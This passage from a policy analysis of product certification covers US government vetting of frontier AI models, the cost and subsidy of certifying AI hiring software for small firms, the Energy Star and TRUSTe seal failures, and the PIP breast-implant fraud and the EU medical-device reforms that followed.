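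According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the stated reasons included a disagreement over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Unlike the loss of a certificate, the measure took the product away from its users, and businesses that had started using Fable 5 went without it for almost three weeks.

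Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

The order could not itself have created a compulsory licence because, as the legal site Just Security explains, that would need authority from a statute, and the order cites none. But the government can also restrict exports, choose which companies get its contracts, and put informal pressure on companies. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request about Anthropic's Mythos model that the company could in theory have ignored, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework has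 to consider all of this, even if no official mentions it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and the Foundation for American Innovation takes a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The term describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the procedure, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can find out the requirements and usually appeal against a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered. It is also unclear whether joining would protect a developer from export controls, since the order does not promise this.

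The Anthropic and OpenAI cases predate the framework, so they can't show how it works in practice, but they do show why a developer might hesitate to refuse federal testing. An American developer that withholds its model breaks no rule but could still lose access to its customers. In South Korea, by contrast, firms have a legal duty to attempt certification but aren't fined if they don't.

A June 2026 draft bill from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year to check their leading models. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create what Fathom (2026) calls a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Licensed verifiers with known rules would be better than unexplained requests from officials, but the bill would extend the problem of lenient verifiers to the most powerful models.

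## Costs for small firms and the help governments give

The ten-person firm is far too small for Illinois's audit law to apply. But if it wants a certificate for its ranking software, it needs much the same tests as a large company, because a laboratory has to test the software on just as many pairs of CVs whoever sells it.

There seems to be no published price for certifying hiring software. Certifiers usually quote for each job, so one can only build a rough figure from official estimates and a few known prices.

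### What a certificate might cost

A firm has to prepare before any assessor arrives. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the EU AI Act, puts the cost of documentation, traceability and providing information at about €8,000 per high-risk system. That figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original Act.

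The firm also needs the standards. If each of the seven main European AI standards costs about as much as DIN's draft on risk management, the set would cost roughly €1,200.

The best guide to the cost of testing is AIDX's assessment of the JobStreet feature, which took 40 working days. If that was one person's full-time work, it would cost €12,800 at the €40 an hour that the Commission's staff paper assumes for information services. A testing firm would add its overheads and profit. The assessor then has to review everything, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per system.

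The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Employing ten people at €40 an hour costs about €64,000 a month. They would still have work to do while waiting for a certificate, but if a quarter of their time were wasted, each month of delay would cost €16,000. An executive at a Korean start-up told KoreaTechDesk in January 2026 that "every compliance document can mean a delayed launch or a lost investor".

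| Item | Rough cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | €8,000 | European Commission, 2021, repeated in 2025 |
| Standards documents | €1,200 | Seven standards at DIN's 2026 price for one draft |
| Bias testing | €12,800 | 40 days' work at the Commission's 2025 hourly rate |
| Assessor's fee | €3,000 to €7,500 | European Commission, 2021 |
| Each month of delay | €16,000 | A quarter of the firm's wages at the same rate |
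| Renewal, per year | €15,800 to €20,300 | The bias test and the assessor's fee again |

The total is roughly €25,000 to €29,500, excluding the costs of delay and renewal. Part of this pays for software documentation that the EU will require even if the firm never hires an outside assessor.

The official total is much lower. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the original impact assessment put a company's maximum costs at €10,000, and the Commission has since said several of its estimates could be too low. The €10,000 presumably excludes work a careful firm would do anyway.

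The Commission also estimates that compliance and verification cost 34% more without harmonised standards. The estimate comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. In it, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, others expected smaller increases, and 40% gave no figure. Counting that last group as expecting no increase gives an average of 34%, while leaving it out gives about 57%. The percentages also suggest that there may have been only 15 or 30 respondents, so neither average is very reliable.

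### One product or fifty

Each product needs its own documentation, test and assessment, which together cost about €26,000. A company only has to buy the standards, learn the rules and set up a quality system once. If learning the rules and setting up the system take one employee half a year, the company-wide cost is about €40,000, including the standards.

The ten-person firm, with one product and €1 million in yearly revenue, would pay €66,000 in the first year, or 6.6% of its revenue. A company with fifty similar products and €50 million in revenue would pay €1.34 million, or 2.7%. The larger company's quality system would probably cost more than the small firm's, but not fifty times as much.

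The gap would be even wider if the large company already employed lawyers and testers. KoreaTechDesk reported that in a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation for start-ups, 98% of the country's AI start-ups lacked a full system for complying with the AI Basic Act.

Uncertainty about the rules may be a bigger difficulty for small firms than money. In autumn 2025 the European Commission asked small and medium-sized firms what made the AI Act hard to implement. Uncertainty about which rules applied came first, at 30%, followed by access to standards, guidance and other tools, at 18%. Limited resources were mentioned by 12%. Telling a small firm clearly whether the law covers its product costs a government little and could save the firm weeks of work.

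### Paying for the same assessment

Vietnam offers the most direct help. Its AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, promises start-ups and small and medium-sized firms support with the cost of conformity assessments, and gives them free model documents, self-assessment tools, training and advice (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, government translation).

Vietnam's law makes certification compulsory for some high-risk systems, which a registered or recognised body must assess before anyone uses them. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess them themselves or hire such a body. A list in force since 15 August 2026 sets which rule applies to each system. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), it has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. The list includes software that ranks pupils but has no entry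 covering employment.

The support is for assessments under the law, so the ten-person firm would probably get nothing towards a voluntary certificate for its ranking software. A firm of the same size whose software ranks pupils could get help, but the amount is unclear. Guidance on assessment methods was still pending when the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reviewed the implementing decree earlier in 2026, and firms will find it hard to budget for an assessment until it is settled what the assessor must do.

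South Korea's help is less specific. Article 17 of its AI Basic Act requires the government to give small and medium-sized firms priority in its AI support programmes. Under Article 30, which contains the certification clause, the Ministry of Science and ICT can give small firms information, administrative help and money for verification and certification, according to ITIF. The ministry's list of headings for the Act, as amended in January 2026, also includes an article on the expenses of using AI products. That article could bring small suppliers more customers, but it isn't aid for certification.

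Article 62 of the EU AI Act instead requires conformity assessment fees to be lower for small and medium-sized firms, in proportion to their size and market. This would help a start-up selling face recognition to stadiums, but not the hiring firm, which would buy any voluntary certificate at the market price. The Act does not compensate the notified body for the discount, so the body has to charge its larger clients more or accept a smaller profit, and it may be tempted to spend less time on the small ones.

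If a government pays for a small firm's certification and the assessor does the same work as for a large company, the certificate means the same as one the large company bought. A buyer, such as a supermarket chain choosing ranking software, doesn't need to know who paid for the test.

A high fee discourages firms that expect to fail, and a full subsidy removes that deterrent. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad product in twenty. If ten bad products apply each year, the test will on average pass one every two years. If the subsidy brings in a hundred, it will pass about five a year, so buyers will meet more bad products with certificates even though the test is no less accurate. Governments would keep some of the deterrent if they made firms pay part of the fee or refused to subsidise a second attempt.

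Singapore instead gives away test software. Its open-source AI Verify toolkit tests conventional machine-learning models for fairness, robustness and explainability. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on language models. The ten-person firm would save the cost of writing such tests, but it would still need suitable CVs, labels for sex and age, and somebody who understands the results. Two weeks of an engineer's time would cost about €3,200 at the Commission's hourly rate.

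The result would be a self-assessment, however good the software is, because the firm chooses the data and can repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. Free software is most useful to a buyer when an independent tester runs it, or when the chain runs it on its own applications.

### Asking less of small firms

Most of the EU's help changes what a small firm has to produce. Under the EU's amendment, adopted in July 2026, small and medium-sized firms may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. The Commission must draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. Quality systems must be proportionate to company size. Small and medium-sized firms can also meet certain elements of the quality system in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. If a large software group owned 40% of the ten-person firm, the firm would probably lose this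 last option.

The law does not allow any of this to reduce protection. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a firm with a simplified quality system must still meet the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The ranking software must therefore meet the same accuracy requirements as a large company's.

A short form does no harm if it only removes repetition. But if it leaves out how the firm chose its test CVs, an authority that investigates a complaint two years later will have less evidence. The Commission estimates that simplified documentation saves somewhat larger companies about a quarter of the €8,000, or €2,000 per system. Whether that saving weakens the evidence depends on which parts of the documentation are cut.

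Governments also help through regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests its system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. Each EU country must have one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others, and under the Act small firms get free access apart from exceptional costs. The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. The ten-person firm probably couldn't use that one, because it would cover only systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model or built into very large online platforms.

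The German AI association KIBV (2026) argued in March that a sandbox's value depends on what firms get out of it. It asked for binding admission deadlines and a formal presumption of conformity for firms that complete the programme. Legislators did not add that presumption to the sandbox rules, and the Act instead requires authorities and notified bodies to take a sandbox report positively into account. This seems about right. Supervisors might spend six months helping the hiring firm fix its data without testing whether the ranking is fair to people over 60. A presumption of conformity would then protect the firm on age fairness even though nobody had examined it.

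Vietnam's law lets state agencies use sandbox results as a basis for recognising a conformity assessment, or for reducing or waiving a firm's duties. A firm avoids paying for the same tests twice if an agency recognises sandbox tests that covered the same requirements. If the agency waives a duty, the buyer has to find out which duty it waived.

### What American toymakers must still send to a laboratory

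The United States has a more precise exemption for small makers of children's products. Laboratory fees are hard to recover on a few hundred hand-made dolls. Congress created the exemption in 2011, after small toymakers complained. To qualify as a "small batch manufacturer", a company must have had no more than $1 million in revenue from consumer products in the previous year, a limit that rises with inflation, and must have made no more than 7,500 units of the product. It must also register with the Consumer Product Safety Commission every year.

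A workshop that sells 2,000 painted wooden trains a year to families with toddlers must still pay an outside laboratory to test the paint for lead and check for small parts that a child could choke on. Cribs, dummies and baby walkers also need outside tests, however few the company makes. But for most of the rest of the toy standard, and for limits on certain plastic softeners, the workshop can rely on other evidence, such as its own tests or its suppliers' records.

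A small maker's toy trains must meet the same safety limits as a large company's, but the proof required is different. Congress kept the outside tests for hazards that can kill or permanently injure a child. American law calls the maker's own statement a "Children's Product Certificate" whether or not a laboratory tested everything, so a shop can't tell from the name who did the checking.

A similar rule could work for hiring software. A small firm might have to buy an outside test of how its software treats men and women with identical CVs, but could check its own record-keeping. The limit on units would work less well. A workshop that makes 7,500 toy trains can harm a limited number of children, whereas software that ranks 400 applicants per vacancy will have ranked more than 7,500 people after nineteen vacancies. An exemption for AI should therefore depend on how many people the system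 affects as well as the size of the company.

### Does this help discourage growth?

ITIF objects to South Korea's policy of giving priority to small firms. It argues that larger companies account for most AI investment and can sell abroad, so favouring small ones may divert money from those best placed to compete. It wants the government to support companies regardless of size, helping start-ups to experiment and large companies to expand.

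That argument is reasonable for research grants but weaker for certification, where the fixed costs already favour the large company. Helping the ten-person firm with its €66,000 cost would offset part of a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its software.

Size thresholds give firms just below them a reason to stay small. The original EU AI Act allowed simplified quality systems only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so a firm with nine would have lost that option by hiring one more. The 2026 amendment extends the option to all small and medium-sized firms, those with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.

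It also opens the simplified documentation form, but not the simplified quality system, to "small mid-caps". The European Commission defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. EACCNY's *Simplified Rules for Small “Mid-Cap” Companies*, a repost of a European Parliament release about similar changes to other laws, describes the aim as avoiding a "cliff-edge" when a company outgrows its category.

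The amendment moves the cutoff to 750 employees, where it hardly matters, because saving €2,000 on documents is too little to stop a company from hiring its 750th employee. The amendment also benefits few companies. The Commission estimated 1,250 mid-caps, but its stated assumptions (38,000 companies, 41% of them using AI, a third of those developing it and a tenth of those covered by the Act) give only about 520. It seems to have left the 41% out of its calculation.

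According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about extending the relief to mid-caps at all. The concern is fair for software that ranks applicants, since a company with 700 employees can afford full documentation and its software may rank millions of people.

A flat grant towards each company's first certificate would avoid most of this. A grant of €10,000 would cover about 15% of the ten-person firm's first-year costs and less than 1% of the fifty-product company's. It would have no size threshold, so no firm would lose it by growing. The assessor would still run every test. Governments would give some money to companies that don't need it, but only €10,000 each.

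## Energy Star and website privacy seals: when a voluntary mark misleads

A grant towards a certificate is well spent only if the certificate helps buyers tell good products from bad ones. For years, two voluntary American marks had checks too weak to make them reliable guides for buyers. Energy Star is a government label for products that use little energy, and TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites.

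### Fifteen labels for products that did not exist

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star in 1992, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined four years later. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models. Manufacturers had good reason to want it, because some buyers got tax credits or rebates and federal agencies generally had to buy products with this label or a similar designation. For most kinds of product, though, manufacturers got the label by submitting their own energy figures.

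Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star by inventing four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products, with made-up figures that met the requirements. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

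One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". An automated system approved the clock because its energy figures were plausible, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. The "room air cleaner" was a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it, all visible in the photograph on its maker's website.

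The programme required an independent check for only four of the 20 products. It rejected two of these, a light bulb and a ventilating fan. For the fan, officials contacted the testing institute named in the application and learned that it had never tested the product. The third, the air cleaner, needed proof that it met a laboratory's safety standard, but officials accepted an email from the manufacturer instead of asking the laboratory. The programme did not respond to the application for the fourth, a string of lights. Of the 16 products that needed no independent check, the programme certified 14 and rejected none.

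GAO's test doesn't show how many real products fell short of the label. The investigators chose what to submit, and one of them told Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, that they moved on to odder products after ordinary ones had passed without real scrutiny. They also didn't examine the checks on products already on sale. For those checks, officials relied partly on manufacturers to test one another's appliances. Competitors' complaints had led to action over LG's refrigerators, but such complaints come only after people have bought the product.

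### Energy Star since 2011

Since 2011, products have needed an independent certifier's approval of test results from an EPA-recognised laboratory to carry the Energy Star label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). A manufacturer may still use its own laboratory if somebody witnesses or supervises the tests, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains. Some manufacturers told GAO that they were considering reducing their participation because of the cost.

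The certifiers also retest products after certification. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* sets the minimum at 5% to 20% of models a year, depending on the category. Certifiers pick at least half of these at random and can pick the rest for other reasons, such as high sales, earlier failures or a tip from a competitor. The brand owner pays for the test. A model that fails loses the label and is named on a public list.

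In 2023 certifiers tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94% according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The rate for 2012 was 93%, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). Lighting accounted for 45 of the disqualified models but only 132 of those tested. Other products accounted for 29 disqualified models and 1,086 tested, a failure rate of under 3%. These rates are rough because some of the disqualified models may have failed tests in an earlier year, and the tested models are not a purely random sample. Still, they suggest that the label is now fairly reliable for most products and was much less reliable for lights. EPA ended the label for most lighting at the end of 2024, citing the general improvement in efficiency.

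In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it would abolish Energy Star, and according to Utility Dive many experienced staff left. Congress then gave EPA $33 million to keep the programme going. Weeks later, EPA and DOE agreed to make DOE the lead agency. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE’s Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* calls the timing of the agreement unusual. EPA expects the transfer to be complete by July 2027 (*ENERGY STAR*, 2026).

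EPA has not updated the Energy Star label's requirements since early 2025. The label is supposed to identify the better products, so the programme normally reviews the requirements for a type of product once about half of those sold carry the label. If nobody tightens the limits as refrigerators improve, an ordinary refrigerator will eventually qualify, and the label, though still accurate, will do little to help buyers find a better one.

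### A seal that bad websites were more likely to have

TRUSTe's seal appeared on the websites of companies such as Microsoft and eBay, often next to a form asking for personal details. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what they reported about themselves. Such lax requirements can lead to adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the most likely to sign up.

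Edelman (2009), of Harvard Business School, looked for this effect in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. He compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's robots entered a new email address in each form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman treated a site as untrustworthy if it failed such tests. He repeated the comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine, whose issuer examined applicants in more detail.

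| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found 50 bad sites among the 924 that TRUSTe had certified. There would have been about 23 if certified sites were bad at the same rate as uncertified ones. One of the 50, which offered "free" gifts, sent or passed on enough data that its tester received 485 emails a week.

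Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These claims may both be true, but they don't explain why the sites that passed did worse than sites that never applied.

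A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's privacy rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer adware, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, but it makes the study a test of what people thought the seal meant. Edelman also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

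Another possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, with more ways to fail. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant. The good result for BBBOnLine is much weaker evidence, because with only 287 sites, three or fewer bad ones would turn up about 7% of the time even if its members were no better than other sites. BBBOnLine was also slow to process applications, and it closed the privacy seal to new applicants before the study came out.

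In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year. The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014) reports that, according to the complaint, the company missed more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 per missed review. EPIC's *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company* (2014) says the settlement also required a detailed yearly filing about the company's checks on children's privacy, which may have been more useful than the payment.

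The missed reviews show that the company's checks were weak after certification as well as before it. They can't explain Edelman's result, because his membership data run only to January 2006.

### When a bad product is worth certifying

A mark separates good products from bad ones only if it is worth more to the seller than it costs to pass with a good product, but less than it costs to pass with a bad one.

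Suppose a one-year certificate for software that ranks job applicants brings the seller €50,000 in extra profit, and each attempt to get it costs €26,000. A firm with fair software passes the first time and gains €24,000. A firm with unfair software could repair it for another €40,000, but it would then spend €66,000 to earn €50,000, so it does not apply. Buyers can therefore rely on the certificate.

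But the second firm could also apply without repairing anything. If its chance of passing is p and it can keep trying, it needs 1/p attempts on average, so the certificate costs it €26,000/p. The table shows its cheapest profitable choice, including a case where the certificate is worth €100,000.

| Chance of passing per attempt | Average cost without repairs | Certificate worth €50,000 | Certificate worth €100,000 |
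|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €520,000 | Stays out | Repairs the software |
| 45% | about €58,000 | Stays out | Applies without repairs |
| 60% | about €43,000 | Applies without repairs | Applies without repairs |

If certification costs €50,000, the mark stops separating fair from unfair software once unfair software passes more than 52% of the time. Energy Star before 2011 was far beyond this point for most products, because submitting a false form cost almost nothing and nearly always earned the label.

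The last column matters for governments that add rewards to a certificate, such as South Korea's preference in public purchasing or the protection in court that Minnesota is considering. A bigger reward leads the unfair firm to repair its software, which is the best outcome, if the test is strict, but to make more attempts at passing if the test is weak. A government should therefore find out how often bad products pass before it makes the certificate more valuable.

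Later sampling can partly make up for weak initial testing. Suppose the scheme retests a fifth of certified products during the year, using the same test. The firm whose unfair software passes 60% of the time then has an 8% chance of being caught. If being caught would cost it €100,000 in refunds and lost customers, its expected cost rises by €8,000 to about €51,000, just enough to deter it from applying.

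This assumes that both firms gain equally from the certificate, but often they don't. A well-known seller whose customers already trust it might gain only €20,000 and decide not to apply. If the unknown firm with unfair software gains €50,000 and the test is weak, it applies and the better firm doesn't, so the certificate becomes a sign of unfair software. Something like this may have happened with TRUSTe, although Edelman did not measure what the seal was worth to each site.

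Buyers should eventually notice that a mark is misleading and ignore it, and sellers would then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because some visitors learned slowly or never learned, so later members benefited from the reputation of its respectable early ones. His figures fit this explanation. None of the 28 sites that had the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, because nobody had tested them in 1998.

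### From refrigerators to ranking software

Some of Energy Star's reforms would be easy to copy for AI. A certification scheme can ask the laboratory directly whether it tested the product, publish the names of products that fail, and have a person read each application. British and German accreditation bodies already forbid certifiers from leaving the certification decision to an AI system, and the alarm clock case is a good reason for that rule.

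Retesting is harder to copy for AI systems. Certifiers try to obtain Energy Star products from ordinary stock, which makes it difficult for a manufacturer to prepare a special unit for the test. GAO also mentions findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results. A firm that runs ranking software on its own servers could manipulate a test more easily, by giving the tester's account a different version. The tester would do better to use a real customer's account, such as the supermarket chain's.

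The biggest difference is that a product can have an Energy Star label only if tests can measure and verify its energy use. A refrigerator that uses more electricity than the limit allows has failed, and its maker can argue only about how the laboratory ran the test. LG and DOE, for example, went to court over the right way to test some refrigerators. Fairness in hiring, like many properties of AI, has no agreed measure, so a firm can choose the one on which its software does best, which raises the chance that unfair software will pass. The firm can also dispute a bad result by proposing another measure, which weakens the threat of a retest.

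Competitors are also less able to test AI systems than household appliances. A manufacturer can buy a rival's refrigerator and measure its energy use, but a software firm's contract may forbid rivals from testing its product. Households can check their electricity bills, while applicants rejected after an AI system ranks them never see the ranking.

Edelman's method could still work for AI certificates, because it doesn't require an agreed, complete definition of a good product. He needed one rough measure that visitors cared about and a way to apply it to sites with and without the seal. A researcher with access to enough ranking products could run the same paired CVs through certified and uncertified products. If the certified products moved women down the list as often as the uncertified ones did, employers would have a good reason to stop paying extra for them.

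## Breast implants, medical devices and factory audits: when the assessed firm pays

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, visited the factory of the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved the company each time. For most of that period, PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, as is usual in product certification. PIP seems to have deceived the auditors rather than corrupted them, although such payment is an obvious possible cause when a certificate turns out to be wrong. An experiment with factory audits in India found widespread false reports where the factories hired the auditors.

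### The gel in the file and the gel in the implants

EU law required a notified body to assess breast implants before sale. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the body had to examine the manufacturer's quality system and the design file, then keep checking that the manufacturer followed the system. PIP's file described a medical silicone gel from an approved supplier. From about 2000, PIP filled many implants with industrial silicone instead. It kept those purchases out of its books and forged invoices to make it look as if it had bought enough medical gel.

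PIP knew in advance about all eight of TÜV's visits. TÜV never examined an implant or audited the business records, so it could not have noticed that the product differed from the file.

The French regulator, AFSSAPS, missed the fraud too. It inspected PIP in June 2001, accepted the company's answers about the faults it found, and did not return for almost nine years. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020) adds that TÜV did not send the regulator its annual reports. Health professionals reported 8 incidents with PIP implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, many of them ruptures. One surgeon wrote to the regulator repeatedly and got no reply. The incident reports, the surgeon's warnings and a tip-off led to an inspection in March 2010.

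Even then AFSSAPS told PIP in advance about the inspection, because it wanted to understand the ruptures and did not suspect fraud. One of the two inspectors described the visit at the trial of PIP's managers, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The inspectors had a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil. On the first day, the production rooms looked normal. On the second day, at another PIP site, they looked through the fence and saw containers labelled with a material they didn't know. The labels were gone by the time they got inside. PIP's managers said the oil had gone into about a thousand samples, but the inspectors had estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant nine kilos per implant.

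AFSSAPS took the implants off the market on 29 March. Most of those made since 2001 contained a different gel from the one described in the file, according to AFSSAPS's *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010). About 300,000 women had received PIP's implants.

AFSSAPS doubts that even a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud, and the inspector admitted that he might have found nothing without the photograph. They may be right, but AFSSAPS missed the fraud for nine years and so has a reason to describe it as well hidden.

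Testing finished implants would have been a more direct check, because PIP could hide drums but not the contents of implants already in clinics. If half the implants contained the wrong gel, a random sample of five would include at least one of them about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The sampling would have to be random and continue for years, since the samples AFSSAPS tested in 2001, near the start of the fraud, passed.

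### Whether the assessor owes patients anything

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so its victims sought compensation from others. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected the claim, partly because it thought the purpose of TÜV's work was to help PIP sell its products, not to protect patients.

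Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. Contrary to the appeal court's view, the Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients.

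Under the Court's ruling, national law determines when a careless notified body must compensate patients. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) overstated the judgment by reporting that TÜV was not liable. National courts reached different results. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

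If an assessor has a duty to investigate only after a warning sign, it has a reason not to look for one. An assessor that never opens the invoices will never see a suspicious one. Similarly, a certifier that never runs paired CVs through the ranking software will have no evidence that the software marks down women. If a scheme is meant to find such faults, its rules have to specify which tests certifiers must run.

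### Stricter assessors and longer waits

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 changed how notified bodies are approved and what they must check. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help to examine any company that wants to become a notified body. A notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples from the factory or the market. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, it must also test important materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the number of devices made. AFSSAPS had recommended a similar comparison after the scandal, and the inspectors had made essentially the same calculation with the nine tonnes of oil.

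These reforms are sensible, although one surprise visit in five years isn't many. They also made assessors scarce, because existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the stricter rules. Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. Only 39 were designated under the new regulation or its companion law on diagnostic tests in March 2023, and 53 by February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

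The institute asked these bodies how long they typically take to issue a new certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer. The percentages below refer to bodies that had issued such certificates under the Medical Devices Regulation.

| Time from contract to certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 32% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
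| More than 18 months | 6% | 41% |

Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Of the 52 bodies that assess devices under this regulation, 38 reported that no more than half of the applications they received were complete.

The EU postponed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the deadline for many devices with certificates under the old law from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates for eleven years after the reform became law. In May 2026 the Commission adopted rules to make notified bodies' work more consistent, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*.

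Some products have disappeared as well. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range. That figure doesn't show how many of the dropped devices were useful and how many had never had good evidence behind them.

It is hard to tell how many bad devices the stricter assessors stop. By February 2026 they had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3%. But roughly four-fifths of the reasons they recorded were administrative, such as an incomplete application or a device outside the assessor's field. Manufacturers may also repair or withdraw a weak product before an assessor formally refuses it.

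Long waits would damage a voluntary AI scheme more than they damage medical device certification, because a ten-person AI firm could skip the certificate and still sell its product, which a device maker can't do. If the firm retrained its model every month, the certificate from an 18-month assessment would also cover a version that was 18 updates old.

### Devices approved in Europe and in America

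Europe's system of private assessors can be compared with the American one, in which a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve high-risk devices. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

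Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for the date, medical field, approval route and company size, among other things, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

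The study cannot show that the European system caused the difference, because companies chose where to apply first. They may have taken their riskiest designs to Europe because approval came sooner there. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, European approval typically came about three years before American approval for new devices that went through the strictest American procedure, which left time for faults to appear in European patients. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices without American approval. The FDA might have stopped some of these, but the makers of others may never have wanted to sell in America. Recalls also depend on somebody finding a fault, so better monitoring can produce more recalls without more harm.

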